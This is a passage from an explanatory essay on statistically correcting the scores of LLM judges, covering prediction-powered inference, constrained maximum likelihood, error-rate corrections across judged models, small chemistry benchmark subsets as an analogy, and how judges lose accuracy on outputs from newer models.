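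where $\tilde s$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the reference label. Suppose that a judge passes 72 percent of 10,000 answers. On 400 other answers, it passes 70 percent and experts pass 62 percent. The judge is 8 points too generous on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate is 64 percent.

The correction requires only that the labelled answers be a random sample of the same kind as the rest, so the tester does not need to know why the judge errs. It does not show where the errors are. A tester who samples by regime can apply it within each regime and weight the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. The usual margins of error may therefore be wrong if the tester keeps making a feature more extreme until the judge fails.

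A more refined version of PPI gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. Even with unlimited judge scores, it can multiply the value of the reference labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and uses random samples. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge agrees with the reference no more often than the judged model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so 400 labels plus any number of judge scores are worth no more than 800 labels.

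The limit arises because such a judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model does, so many of the answers it rejects are correct. For example, if a judge is right 90 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the factor is 2.8 when half of the model's answers are correct and 1.6 when 90 percent are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are correct.

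In tests by Dorner and colleagues on multiple-choice questions and conversations, the factor for yes-or-no scores stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They expect larger savings where checking an answer is considerably easier than producing it.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in return for less random error. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the judged model's failure rate, the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. It picks the values that make all the observed labels most probable, but restricts the judge's two rates to ranges that the human labels support. For example, if people found 20 failures and the judge caught 15 of them, its catch rate would have to be between about 62 and 83 percent.

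On toxic comments and unsafe responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, roughly what 10 percent more labels would achieve. A stratified version, which estimates the three rates separately in several groups of cases, reduced it by up to about 30 percent, about as much as 40 percent more labels would. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the same labels both to set the ranges and to make the estimate.

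Their groups are bands of judge confidence, which are easy to form but differ from regimes because the same band holds both cases the judge gets confidently wrong and cases it gets confidently right. The same equations would work with regimes as the groups, and would then also estimate how lenient or strict the judge is in each regime.

### Reusing a correction on another model

An older correction comes from medical screening. If a judge accepts a fraction $q_1$ of correct answers and rejects a fraction $q_0$ of incorrect ones, and passes a fraction $p$ of all answers, the true share of correct answers is

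$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats this and PPI as two approaches to the same problem. A tester using the older formula could save labels by measuring $q_0$ and $q_1$ once and reusing them for every model, but this is valid only if the judge's error rates don't vary between models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which the judges' error rates differed between the models being judged. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 22 to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated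 its lead at about 14 points.

The cause was visible in the denominator of the formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The denominator was 0.38 to 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 to 0.18 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. On mathematics the difference between the models was smaller and not statistically clear, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two were practically equal. The regime a tester examines therefore includes the judged model. Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0$, $q_1$ and the denominator for each judged model, with margins of error.

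### Small subsets in chemistry

The small "diet" subsets of GMTKN55 are most useful while chemists are still developing a functional. *Exploring Avenues Beyond Revised DSD Functionals* (2021) explains that changing certain parameters means recalculating the whole database, which makes a thorough search impractical. According to Yang, Tim Gould chose the subsets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate subsets and keeps the best.

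Morgante and Peverati estimated a functional's average error on all 1,505 entries from its errors on just 20, using a weighted sum plus a constant. The estimate was usually within a few tenths of a kcal/mol of the true average. For ωB97M-V, the estimate was 1.91 and the true average was 1.83. But for B97M-V, the estimate was 2.29 and the true average was 2.81, an error that wrongly placed B97M-V ahead of ωB97X-V.

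These 20 entries come from only eight of the 55 sets. None is from SIE4x4, which exposes delocalization error. If a change to a functional doubled its errors on SIE4x4 and left its other errors unchanged, the estimated average would stay the same.

A subset also has the gaps of its source, such as GMTKN55's lack of transition metals. It may also suit one question but not another. *Benchmarking Basis Sets for Density Functional Theory Thermochemistry Calculations* (2024) used 139 of the 150 reactions in the largest diet subset to compare basis sets, the mathematical functions from which programs build orbitals. The reactions included only 19 negatively charged species, although such species should be especially sensitive to one of the choices being tested.

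Some developers report results for the full database. *Empirical Double-Hybrid Density Functional Theory* (2019), for example, mentions the smaller sets but gives all its statistics for the whole of GMTKN55. A developer of an AI judge could similarly use a small representative set for quick checks between versions, then test the judge again on the labels for each regime before relying on it.

### Regimes that nobody listed

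The main weakness of sampling by regime is that it finds errors only in regimes that someone thought of or happened to sample. Adding labels to the listed regimes does not reduce this weakness. Dorner and colleagues consider it infeasible to list and correct every bias of an LLM judge by hand.

A random sample of real outputs is of limited help in finding an unlisted regime where the evaluator fails. Suppose that such a regime makes up 1 percent of outputs and the evaluator is right on half of them. If the evaluator is 90 percent accurate overall, 400 random cases will contain about 40 errors, only about two of them from this regime. Someone reading all 40 would probably not notice what the two had in common. Yet the regime can matter a great deal when a developer picks the highest-scoring output from thousands.

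Unusual cases can expose failures that a sample of ordinary ones would miss, as mindless molecules do in chemistry. Morgante and Peverati's database includes a category of "unbiased" cases, on which two double hybrids had average errors of 5.1 and 9.8 kcal/mol, compared with 1.3 and 1.8 on the whole of GMTKN55. To test an AI evaluator, a program could generate tasks by combining subjects, languages, formats, lengths and types of mistake at random. The tasks should have answers that a program can check, because experts may find strange combinations as hard to judge as the evaluator does.

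When these cases produce errors, the tester can look for a feature they share, add it to the list of regimes and collect new labels to test it. The errors that suggested the feature should not count as evidence for it.

### Held-back regimes and repeated tests

If a developer sees a judge's errors in ten regimes and rewrites its instructions to mention all ten, the judge may improve only on those ten. Testing the judge on regimes the developer has not seen would show whether the improvement is general. These regimes should include difficult cases, since the models that Chen and colleagues trained on hard mathematics did well on easier problems, but those trained on easy problems struggled with harder ones.

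New cases from a known regime can also show whether the map is useful. In the invented example, 200 new cases from the rare regime should contain about 20 errors if the overall accuracy of 90 percent holds there, or about 96 if the accuracy measured in that regime holds. If the actual number is closer to 20, the regime was probably a chance pattern in the first set of labels.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether AI judges stay accurate on answers from newer models. They trained each of three models as a judge in three ways, producing nine judges, using answers from older, weaker models. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was right. All nine were less accurate on mathematics answers from newer, stronger models than on the older answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

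The drop may be partly because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. But retraining on the newer answers improved all nine judges, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the old training data also contributed. Singh and colleagues found that the judges also lost some accuracy on unfamiliar questions, even ones from the same dataset.

Repeating a test takes less work when only the judge has changed, because the tester can run the new judge on the old labelled outputs and compare the two judges case by case. When the judged model changes, the tester must label at least some of its new outputs. With 50 new labels in the rare regime of the example, the margin of error would be 14 points, so the tester could detect a large change but not a small one. The tester should also save every verdict with its date, in case the provider changes the judge without announcing it.
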